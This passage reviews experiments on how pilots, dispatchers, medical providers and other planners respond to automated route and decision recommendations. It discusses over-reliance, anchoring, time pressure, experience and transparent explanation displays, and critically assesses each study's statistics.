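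Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the request group and one sketcher. Smith and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which is a strong claim to base on a comparison of four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. The chi-square test they used for the first two cases gives a *p* of about 0.30 here, which means that differences at least this large would arise about 30% of the time if the design had no effect. The researchers predicted the direction of the difference in advance, which gives the result some support. But the experiment doesn't establish how much a poor suggestion raises the risk of a poor choice. It also can't show that an unrequested suggestion is worse than a requested one, since those two groups differed by a single pilot.

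Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes of more than one class, so at least three of the four who accepted the poor suggestion, an eastern route, had examined an alternative. Several saw the suggested route, produced a western one, and then found on the turbulence display that the western route had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They rejected it for that reason, saw no other plausible option, and went back to the eastern route. They showed no sign of considering what would happen if the storms beside the eastern route moved or grew.

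One of these pilots compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He later drew a western route, rejected it because turbulence was forecast up to 29,000 feet, and accepted the suggested route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer a western route. A pilot in the request group also found turbulence on his western route, but he kept the route and raised the altitude of the affected leg.

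Sketchers also made serious errors. The one who chose the eastern route drew it without any suggestion. He picked each leg by looking at the storms near his current waypoint and never compared going east with going west. Afterward he, too, said the western route was clearly better. Layton and colleagues call this strategy *elimination by aspects*, discarding an option because it fails on one criterion without weighing its other merits. Another sketcher flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two sketchers made six attempts each before settling on a route. The figure of one in ten therefore covers only one kind of bad plan and makes unaided planning look better than it was.

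Case 4, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no agreed best answer. A single storm near Dallas was drifting northeast. The northern detour saved 368 pounds of fuel and three minutes, but it broke a common rule among pilots to pass upwind of a storm. The program suggested going north. Seven pilots in the automatic group did so, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, using more fuel for a wider margin of safety. An experimenter who labeled the northern route "right" would have counted those ten as under-relying on the program, although they may only have weighed safety and fuel differently.

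The pilots chose only acceptable plans in Cases 1, 2 and 4, so the evidence of harm comes from a single storm, in Case 3. The fixed order of the cases makes that evidence harder to interpret. Before Case 3, the automatic group had received two sound suggestions, which may have made its members more willing to accept the next one. A poor suggestion in the first case might have had a different effect.

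### The repeat with dispatchers

In 1993, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* described a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. The study examined when the program's suggestions influenced the dispatchers' planning, for better or worse, and how their thinking changed. Pilots change routes from the cockpit, but planning routes is a dispatcher's central task. That experience could help dispatchers notice a poor suggestion, or make them quicker to accept a route that looks familiar.

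Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) then brought together the results from the dispatchers and the pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that leaving the final decision to a person, the usual safeguard against brittleness, works better or worse depending on the program's role. A suggestion that arrives while the person is still working out the problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives.

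The paper states this conclusion for all 57 participants together. It supports the view that early suggestions influence dispatchers as well as pilots, but it doesn't show whether the effect was as strong in dispatchers. In the automatic group, 40% of pilots accepted the poor route, and that rate can't be assumed to hold for dispatchers. The evidence is stronger that professional experience did not make suggestions harmless. Among the pilots, Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between performance and the amount or type of flying experience.

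### Correcting a plan from an unreliable aid

In the flight-planning experiments, people could ignore the suggestion and draw a new route. A more recent study gave participants a complete plan and asked them to correct it. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, recruited 247 people online for a simulated truck-dispatch task. Each participant had to maximize revenue by sending standard, refrigerated and hazardous-materials trucks to regions on a map. A long-haul truck could cover up to three adjoining regions and a short-haul truck up to two.

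Participants worked through four maps, each with a plan from a different simulated aid. The plans were worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total. "Accuracy" here therefore means a plan's value as a share of the best possible, rather than how often the aid was right, as in most studies of advice. The researchers designed the poor plans to look plausible, but a novice who checked the figures could find the faults and fix them.

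After each map, participants rated their trust in the aid. They trusted the perfect aid more than the 40% aid, and when they ranked all four, they tended to place more trust in the more accurate ones. Yet their final plans were significantly worse with each of the other three aids than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues conclude that participants could recognize a poor aid and still perform worse because of it. They suggest this is due to *anchoring*, in which people start from a given value and adjust too little, even when they have reason to doubt it.

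On average, participants trusted the aid more when it was more accurate, but the relationship was weak. Accuracy accounted for between 1.5% and 6.5% of the variation in trust, depending on the map. Trust also fell as the session went on, regardless of the aid's accuracy. A participant's trust rating was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the plan they were shown.

The evidence for anchoring is weaker still, because the study compared aids with one another and not with planning from scratch. Participants who received the perfect plan could get the best possible result by leaving it alone, while those who received a worse plan had to find improvements. The second group would perform worse even if nobody anchored.

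A group without an aid would help to show whether a poor suggested plan holds people back. Suppose the best plan on a map earns $1,000 and people who start with a $400 plan finish with one worth $700. If people who start with an empty map reach $800, the poor plan held the first group back. If they also reach $700, the poor plan did no harm, and the perfect plan simply helped those who received it. The study's results fit either possibility, so they don't support the recommendation by Frame and colleagues that developers should improve an aid until it is close to 100% accurate before people use it. Even a plan worth 80% of the best could help someone who would have reached only 70% alone.

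The effect also faded on later maps. The aid's accuracy accounted for 3.4% of the variation in people's performance on the first map and 3.9% on the second, but only 1% and 0.3% on the last two, where the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the aids less as their trust declined. Practice may also have contributed, since people who have learned to build a good plan depend less on the one they receive.

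The participants were novices, and Frame and colleagues point out that professional dispatchers may also be more motivated to check a plan. Participants who claimed more familiarity with route planning trusted the aids more (a correlation of 0.23) and performed worse (−0.23). The pattern was similar for familiarity with algorithms. Overconfidence might explain this, but so might careless participants who gave high ratings to everything.

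### What changes in the planner's thinking

Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for what their pilots did. Several processes could produce that outcome. Planners may anchor on the suggestion and change too little, search less widely, search widely but judge the alternatives more harshly than the suggestion, or accept the suggestion to save effort.

The evidence is clearest for *narrower search*. In Case 1, six of the ten sketchers worked out more than one specific route, compared with one of the ten pilots in each of the other groups. None of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program worked out routes on both sides of the storm. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and because pilots were randomly assigned to groups, it is reasonable to attribute them to the program's design.

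But suggestions don't always narrow the search. In Case 3, the automatic group explored more than one class of route more often than either other group, and a similar but weaker tendency appeared in Case 4. Smith and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the situation. Perhaps a suggested route that looks comfortable ends the search, as in Case 1, while one that passes between two severe storms prompts pilots to look for another.

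The way route classes were counted may also contribute to this reversal. Pilots in the automatic group started with an eastern route on the screen, so they needed to produce only one western route to have examined two classes, while sketchers had to draw a route in each. If the researchers counted the suggested route as one of the two, the same amount of work would make the automatic group look more thorough. Even so, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group considered routes other than the suggested one.

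Several pilots in the automatic group then rejected their own alternative, the western route, because of moderate turbulence, but did not question the forecast on which the program's eastern route depended. Holding their own route to a stricter standard is consistent with *biased evaluation*, and the program's suggestion may have caused that bias.

There are two reasons for caution. The sketcher who chose the eastern route had seen no suggestion, but he also eliminated the western side on a single criterion, so some of the poor evaluation may be an ordinary shortcut that people use in complex problems. The automatic group also knew that the program had searched for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, and pilots may have taken those limits as the standard for a good route. The western route failed that standard and the eastern one met it, so a pilot could apply it evenly to both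 and still choose the worse plan. In that case, the program would have influenced which criterion pilots used, but not how fairly they compared the routes.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing every pilot the same two routes and varying only which one the program recommends. If pilots objected to turbulence on the western route only when the program recommended the eastern one, the recommendation would be biasing their evaluation. If they objected equally often whichever route it recommended, the shortcut or the criterion would be the better explanation.

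If *saving effort* is the explanation, planners with a suggestion should look at less information. The request group fits this best. In Case 3, one of its members opened the wind display, compared with five sketchers, and six looked at the weather fronts, compared with ten sketchers, though the researchers found no clear statistical difference between groups. The automatic group opened the wind display as often as the sketchers did, and all 30 pilots looked at the radar. Saving effort is therefore a poor explanation for the automatic group's errors in Case 3, but it may have contributed to those in Case 1, where half the group skipped the jet routes.

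Counting displays is a crude measure of effort, because a pilot can open a display and barely read it. In the truck study, a participant who changes one region and stops may be anchoring on the original plan, or may have decided that further checking isn't worth the trouble. Either way, the final plan is too close to the first. Higher pay for better plans could help distinguish the two explanations, since it should reduce deliberate skipping of checks more than it reduces anchoring.

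*Anchoring* is the hardest of the four to identify in these data. In Cases 2 and 3, the sketchers' routes varied more than those of the other groups, as they would if the other groups had anchored on the program's route. But plans will also be more alike when a program returns the same route to everyone who sets the same limits, even if each pilot evaluates that route carefully. To detect anchoring, an experimenter would need to start two groups of planners from different plans and measure whether each group's edited plans stayed closer to its own starting plan than to the other group's.

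The distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. Asking planners for their own plan first could counter anchoring, and a program that critiques their reasons could expose a one-sided comparison. Neither remedy would necessarily have helped the sketcher who chose the poor eastern route on his own, since he had made his own plan first and never compared it with a western one.

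## Experiments on the advisor's accuracy, time pressure and the planner's experience

A planner who has been getting sound advice has less reason to examine the next recommendation closely. The flight-planning experiments can't show how an advisor's record affects people's responses to its errors, because each pilot received only one clearly poor suggestion. Researchers have mostly studied that question with shorter tasks, in which a participant can receive dozens of wrong recommendations in one session.

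### When usually good advice is wrong

In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose targets in a military simulation. They varied how reliable the automated aid was and whether it supplied information or a decision. When the aid was right, people decided faster than without it.

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) used the same kind of task with 100 participants and reported results for right and wrong advice separately. A map showed three enemy units, six friendly artillery units that could attack them, and a headquarters. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy and the best-placed artillery unit. The aid recommended a pairing, such as "E2-A3", and an "Information"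 button showed the distances it was based on. Fixed rules about distance determined which of the 18 possible pairings was correct, so this is a study of target selection rather than planning, though the task has something in common with assigning scarce vehicles or crews.

After practice, everyone did 50 trials without advice, then 50 with advice that was always right, and then 200 with advice that was right 80% of the time. The researchers told participants only that the advice was highly but not perfectly reliable. They had selected the participants from 795 people for their variants of a gene that affects the balance of the brain chemicals dopamine and norepinephrine. Half had variants associated with low activity of the enzyme the gene encodes, and half with high activity. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

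| Trials | Low-activity group | High-activity group |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Advice always right | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Advice right 80% of the time, all trials | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| – when the advice was right | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| – when the advice was wrong | 86.5 | 75.4 |

When the advice was wrong, the high-activity group's accuracy fell to 75.4%, about seven points below its own accuracy without advice. The low-activity group was slightly more accurate on those trials than it had been without advice. Both groups still did better overall with the imperfect aid than with none, because they gained on the four trials in five where the advice was right. Because the unaided trials always came first, practice may explain some of that gain, and comparing against those trials may understate the harm from wrong advice.

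Neither group accepted the advice blindly. Even the high-activity group made errors on only a quarter of the trials with wrong advice, and the advice probably didn't cause all of those errors, since the group also made errors on 17.5% of the trials with no advice.

Participants' use of the "Information" button suggests how the errors came about. They almost never pressed it during the 50 trials with perfect advice, and they seldom pressed it later when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the low-activity group pressed it more than twice as often as the high-activity group. Nothing on the screen marked a recommendation as wrong, so people who checked mainly the wrong ones had probably noticed something odd on the map first. If so, a planner who stops looking at the map also misses the signs that a recommendation needs checking.

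Participants who checked more trusted the aid less (a correlation of −0.64). Most studies of advice have found a weaker link between attitude and behavior.

The genetic explanation is tentative. Parasuraman and colleagues ask for replication in larger samples and note that studies of another dopamine-related gene have found weak and inconsistent links to memory and mental control. They also excluded everyone with other combinations of variants, so the average of the two groups does not estimate the average for people in general.

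These figures average over 40 wrong recommendations, and after the first few, participants knew from experience that the aid could fail. A dispatcher whose program fails once a month is more like a participant who sees the first error after 50 perfect recommendations, and the average may hide how people respond to that first error. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

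A more accurate advisor can be safer even if people catch a smaller share of its errors, because it makes far fewer of them. Suppose a better advisor is right 95% of the time, and the high-activity group grows so used to it that the group's accuracy on wrong advice drops from 75.4% to 50%. If the group's accuracy on right advice stays at 90.6%, its overall accuracy rises from 87.6% to 88.6%. Wrong advice would then lead to a wrong decision in 2.5% of all cases, compared with 4.9% before. The better advisor would be worse only if its remaining errors were much more harmful, as they could be if it failed mainly in rare and dangerous weather.

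### Information or a recommendation

An advisor can also supply only information and leave the decision to the user. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared one such aid with three that supplied decisions in different forms. At the higher of two reliability levels, errors by the decision aids reduced users' accuracy more than errors by the information aid did. At the lower level, errors by either type of aid reduced accuracy. The researchers concluded that designers who can't guarantee a fully reliable decision aid should give users information, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

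The difference probably arises because someone who receives only distances must still compare the pairings, and may notice that a figure doesn't fit the map, while someone who receives a finished pairing can accept it without comparing anything. But wrong information can mislead people too, as the results at low reliability show.

A more recent experiment seems to favor recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers. Each worked through 12 short cases of injured children, based on past patients, and decided within a time limit whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. This is a classification task because the judgments are yes-or-no.

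Participants had no aid in three of the cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as a voice reported them, and it marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a recommendation on each treatment after the voice had finished. The experimenters set the aid to give each participant nine right recommendations and three wrong ones.

The analysis gives odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio above 1 means the odds were higher with the first kind of help named in that row.

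| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone vs. no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations vs. no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations vs. information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the combination of information and recommendations was clearly better than no aid. The experiment doesn't show that recommendations add anything to information, because the interval in the last row includes 1. It also doesn't show that information alone is useless. The cases were deliberately very hard, and participants without an aid were right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

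In 134 of 408 decisions, the participant answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Participants who did see the recommendation rarely changed their answers. When their answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, they switched to the right answer in 15 of 66 cases, a relative AI reliance of 0.23. When their answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases, a relative self-reliance of 0.94.

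It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the recommendations. In the cases that included them, the answers that participants settled on before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time. With information alone, the corresponding figure was 55%, although both displays had shown the same kind of information up to that point. Some of this gap arises because a wrong answer that a participant corrected after a recommendation appeared no longer counts as an early answer. But participants corrected only 16 answers at that stage, too few to explain the whole gap, and the rest may be due to chance.

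The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman measured the harm done by an aid's errors, while Mastrianni and colleagues compared average accuracy. A recommendation can raise average accuracy and still do more harm than plain information when it is wrong. The timing also differed. People in the targeting task saw the recommendation while working out an answer, whereas most of the medical providers had already chosen an answer before seeing it.

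In the medical study, 18 participants said they had taken the recommendations into account, and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried that rejecting a recommendation could bring legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them, and one surgical resident expected to be more afraid to go against the AI in real practice. McLaughlin and Spiess describe this kind of penalty for departing from advice. An online experiment with anonymous answers imposes no such penalty, so it may underestimate how often people would follow wrong advice at work.

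### Time pressure

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested the prediction that planners rely more on the software when they are short of time. In their planning task, participants assigned missiles on several ships to missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission, and there were too few missiles for all the missions. A good plan covered the most important missions, used missiles with a high chance of hitting, and drew on ships that were due back in port soon.

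Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the program for one. The program's plan always satisfied the fixed requirements but was usually not the best available, and participants learned this during training. The analysis covers 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had five minutes for each of two scenarios. In the high-pressure scenario, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priority of the missions, which left 90 seconds to plan again.

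The prediction held in a narrow sense, in that the odds of calling on the program more often were twice as high in the high-pressure scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans did not differ significantly, nor did the sequences of actions participants used to build them. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to harm performance, or that the program made up for the lost time.

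The high-pressure scenario also required more planning. The new orders made the first plan obsolete, so participants had to make a second one, which gave them another occasion to ask for help. The researchers checked that the two scenarios produced similar behavior in the first three and a half minutes, which makes it unlikely that one set of missions was harder. But that check can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of replanning. A third scenario, with the same new orders and plenty of time, could do so. The study also counted requests for a plan, but a person who requests a plan may still change or discard it.

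Participants' comments afterward show why an average can mislead. Some refused to use the program because they didn't know how it worked and believed they could do better by hand. Most of them thought it wasn't worth the effort to learn. The researchers observed that the new orders affected this group most. Several participants realized only later that they should have asked the program for a new plan, and said they had been under too much pressure to think of it.

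An experienced Air Force officer, used to planning flights with a computer, accepted the program's plans as "good enough". A participant with the same attitude got the best score in the high-pressure scenario. After the orders changed, this participant asked for a new plan and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles. An imperfect plan can be a good starting point when there is no time to make another, if the planner knows what to change.

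Whether time pressure makes planners rely more on the program may depend on whether they see its recommendation before or after reaching their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments outside planning that seem to conflict. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction first, and people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had answered, and people with more time were more likely to change their answer to match it. In both experiments, people under time pressure stayed closer to whichever answer came first. If planners behave the same way, a hurried dispatcher would keep a suggested route that she saw first, but would also keep a route she had already drawn herself if the program then recommended against it.

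In an experiment on choosing medications, which Mastrianni and colleagues also describe, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice before making their own decision. This creates a difficulty for designers who want planners to think before they see the advice. None of the participants in the three experiments were experts in the task, so it is uncertain whether trained planners would gain as much.

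### Experience

Experience may mean years in a profession, familiarity with AI in general, or time spent with a particular program. The experiment by Kahn and colleagues mainly concerns military education and familiarity with AI. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

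Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In each of ten trials, they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could confirm or change their answer. In some trials they were told that the advisor had been extensively tested and trained, and in others that its testing and training were still in progress.

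Kahn and colleagues report that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. In a second analysis, limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI, the rate was 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1). In both analyses, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

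The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice (in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets) far more often than they followed wrong advice. That result is doubtful because the analysis is described as covering advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its trial counts are close to those expected for AI advice of any kind. For the public, 702 people with five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 such trials, and the analysis includes 1,592. For the cadets, about 524 would be expected and 516 are reported. The counts therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. A person who kept that answer would count as having rejected right advice, even though there was nothing to switch to. If so, the 45% figures provide little evidence of algorithm aversion.

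There was also little reason to follow the advice in this experiment. The design randomized whether the advice was right, with as many wrong conditions as right ones, so in a task with two possible answers the advice was no better than a coin toss. Participants didn't know this, but those who ignored the advice lost nothing on average.

The description of the advisor affected cadets more than the public. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that the advisor had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still in progress. Among the public, the figures were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. It is sensible to trust a well-tested tool more, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets had no way to check it.

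Training is only one possible explanation for the cadets' better results. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the public sample came from several countries. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct compared with 52%, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in results. Cadets also differ from serving officers in that most have never had to choose a target or a plan under real conditions. The task itself, identifying an aircraft from a picture, doesn't involve making a plan.

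Imperfect automation also affects experienced professionals. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. When the automation was imperfect, their performance fell significantly, and they felt more confident that they could do the job without it than they did when it was reliable. This was a detection task, but the participants did such work professionally. The result agrees with that of Layton and colleagues, who saw no clear link between pilots' flying experience and their performance. The medical study also found no clear association between whether participants were still in training and how accurate their decisions were.

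Experience with a particular program could help more, because it lets a planner learn where that program fails. The Air Force officer in the strike-planning study had learned to use automated plans in general, but he first encountered the study's program in an hour-long session.

### Blame when results come late

Planners get feedback late, and it is especially hard to interpret when it follows a chain of decisions, some based on good advice and some on bad, because planners have to work out which decision caused the result. Computer scientists call this the *credit assignment problem*. It becomes harder when several advisors contributed to the plan.

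Suppose one program recommends routes to a flight dispatcher and another recommends how much reserve fuel to load. A flight diverts because its route passed too close to a storm. The dispatcher concludes that the fuel program recommended too little fuel. She adds fuel to every later flight but keeps accepting routes that pass close to storms. She now relies too little on the fuel program, which was sound, and too much on the faulty route program. Her overall compliance rate may still look reasonable, and the next diversion may strengthen her distrust of the fuel program.

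Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, looked for this kind of mistake in a naval strategy game. The player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI advisor recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. Both advisors were working programs trained on simulated games. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the game went on. The screen showed the running score, but not how much each decision had contributed to it. The analysis covers 26 people, who played six games each.

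Neither advisor's strategy was the best available. The defensive advisor tended to launch several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored better when they launched defenders later and a few at a time. The offensive advisor tended to attack early, but according to Parakh and Feigh, the timing of the attack affected the score less than the timing of the defense. A player who lost after following both advisors therefore had more to gain by overriding the defensive one.

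After bad games, many players kept defending as before but delayed their attack, in effect no longer following the offensive advisor's timing. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defense and held aircraft in reserve, without reconsidering how they used their defenders. After heavy losses, players also tended to become more cautious overall, which took them further from the strategy that scored best. This tendency was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043) and was not clear after milder losses.

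The experiment provides weaker evidence of misplaced blame than its title suggests. The main statistical test is meant to show that players who attacked early changed their timing more after bad games. But when its coefficients are converted back into counts, they match the number of games with each combination of attack timing and result, regardless of what the player did next. Of 15 games with an early attack, 11 ended badly, compared with 2 of 12 with a late attack. The test therefore seems to show that early attacks went with bad results, which would make delaying the attack a reasonable response. The counts cast doubt on the claim that players were correcting the wrong thing, although they don't prove that delaying helped, because harder games might explain both the early attacks and the bad results.

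Another limitation is that Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from players' scores rather than from a proof. They also collected ratings of trust in each advisor and comments on its mistakes, but did not analyze them. They therefore inferred blame from changes in play, although a player might delay an attack without blaming anyone. An experimenter could test for misplaced blame directly by making one of two advisors faulty, asking players after each loss which one they held responsible, and measuring how often they followed each advisor in the next game.

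### Why some studies find over-reliance and others aversion

In the studies described so far, some people accepted poor plans and others ignored good advice. Several differences between the studies could explain this contrast, even if people felt the same way about algorithms in all of them.

The timing of the advice probably explains part of the difference between the pilots and the medical providers. The pilots who received an automatic suggestion saw it before they had a route of their own, and some kept the suggestion even though it was poor. The medical providers mostly had an answer when the recommendation came, and most kept it. Both groups may have been reluctant to give up the plan they already had. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, and the same is true of most experiments that ask for an answer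 before giving the advice.

People's first experience of the advisor may also matter. Participants in the targeting study had just seen 50 perfect recommendations when the errors began, whereas the medical providers had seen none and knew only that the system could make mistakes. Parakh and Feigh cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues on checking kitchen rules, in which people whose first suggestion was correct relied on the AI more than people whose first suggestion was incorrect. An experiment that begins with good advice may therefore find over-reliance that it would not find if the same advice came in a different order.

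Instructions and rewards also differ. The strike planners were told that the program's plan was probably not the best, and the top performer would win a $60 gift certificate. Someone trying to beat everyone else has an understandable reason to refuse such a plan. A planner at work, who needs an acceptable plan for each of twenty flights, has more reason to accept one.

The same behavior can look like over-reliance or under-reliance depending on whether researchers compare error rates or error counts. In the targeting study, the high-activity group made errors on 24.6% of trials with wrong advice and 9.4% of trials with right advice, which suggests that accepting bad advice was the bigger problem. But right advice was four times as common, so the average member of the group made about 15 errors when the advice was right and 10 when it was wrong. Some of the 15 may have occurred because time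 ran out, but the person could have avoided the others by following the aid.

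## Experiments on explanations and on matching the planner's priorities

Telling planners to be more suspicious of advice would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. An explanation might reduce both, because a planner who can see why a program recommended a plan can compare those reasons with what she knows. Researchers working for the US military have tested this idea, mostly with software that recommends routes or plans for teams of robotic vehicles.

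### What, why and what next

Much of this work uses a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model draws on a theory of *situation awareness*, in which people notice what is around them, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. It divides what an advisor can show into three corresponding levels. Level 1 covers the proposed action, Level 2 the reasoning behind it, and Level 3 the expected outcome. Uncertainty about the outcome belongs to Level 3, but some experiments add it separately.

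*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an interface that showed all of this for a single plan. In the plan, an unmanned aircraft, Hawk, and a ground vehicle, Panther, search for a man.

| Level | What the planner sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proposed action | Send Hawk and Panther to search |
| 2 | The reasons | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both can search where visibility is poor |
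| 3 | The expected outcome | Hawk will arrive first, and Panther will move quickly on the base road |
| 3, with uncertainty | What could make the forecast wrong | The length of the search is uncertain, and the plan assumes a quick one |

A planner doesn't necessarily need every level. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry could manage with the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara found no experiment that had tested this.

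A transparent display should lower trust in a program if it reveals that the program is unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore judge a display by whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. They also count cases where the planner rejects a wrong plan but replaces it with another wrong one.

### Two ranked plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked college students to direct a team of unmanned vehicles. In each mission, the software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. According to *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays.

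The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The third added predictions and uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Plan A was right in five of every eight missions. In the other three, it was wrong because of information from outside the software, such as an intelligence report or the commander's goals. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant, and could catch a wrong plan by comparing it with the messages.

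Bhaskara gives the rates at which participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The last column of the table combines the two rates, weighted for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Reasons added | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
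| Predictions and uncertainty added | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

Always choosing Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, and participants with the basic display did only slightly better. Adding reasons raised the rates of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice by more than ten points each, so participants got better at telling the two apart rather than just more trusting or more suspicious. With the third display, they accepted right advice at almost the same rate but rejected considerably more of the wrong advice. They took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not report a higher workload.

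These are among the best results for explanations in a task that involves choosing a plan, but the experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be in an operations center. Participants had only two plans to choose from, so rejecting the wrong one left them with the right one. The advice was also wrong more than a third of the time, which gave participants a strong reason to keep checking.

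Bhaskara points out that the explanations were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Real explanations can share the program's faults. If a program has no data about a runway closure, it can't list the closure among its uncertainties, and it may report high confidence in a route that nobody can use. A list of the factors it used could still help a dispatcher who notices that runway closures aren't on it, but noticing an omission is harder than reading a warning about fog.

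### Separating predictions from uncertainty

Mercado's third display added predictions and uncertainty together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. In a follow-up experiment, Stowers and colleagues compared a display that gave the plans and the reasons, a second that added predictions, and a third that also added uncertainty. Participants performed best with the third, and Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in rejecting wrong advice, which agrees with Mercado's experiment. But Bhaskara notes that the original account lacks the statistics needed to tell whether the differences between the displays were larger than chance would produce.

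*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research program, reports, however, that participants in the follow-up took significantly longer to decide when they had more to read. The follow-up used a different layout, with most of the text and a set of sliding bars below the map, which may explain why its participants slowed down when Mercado's did not. A few extra seconds hardly matter for one mission but add up for a dispatcher with twenty flights.

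Participants also gave the display with uncertainty the lowest usability ratings, although they performed best with it. A company that chose between displays by asking its dispatchers which they liked could easily pick the one that led to more errors. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may lower both usability and trust. In Mercado's experiment, participants trusted the software's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but in the follow-up, uncertainty produced no significant gain in trust.

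### When an extra detail restores complacency

Another group of experiments shows that more information can also make people worse at catching errors. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied *complacency*, the tendency to accept a recommendation without checking it. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. A program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route.

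Wright and colleagues compared three groups. One saw only that the program recommended a change. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third also saw the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour.

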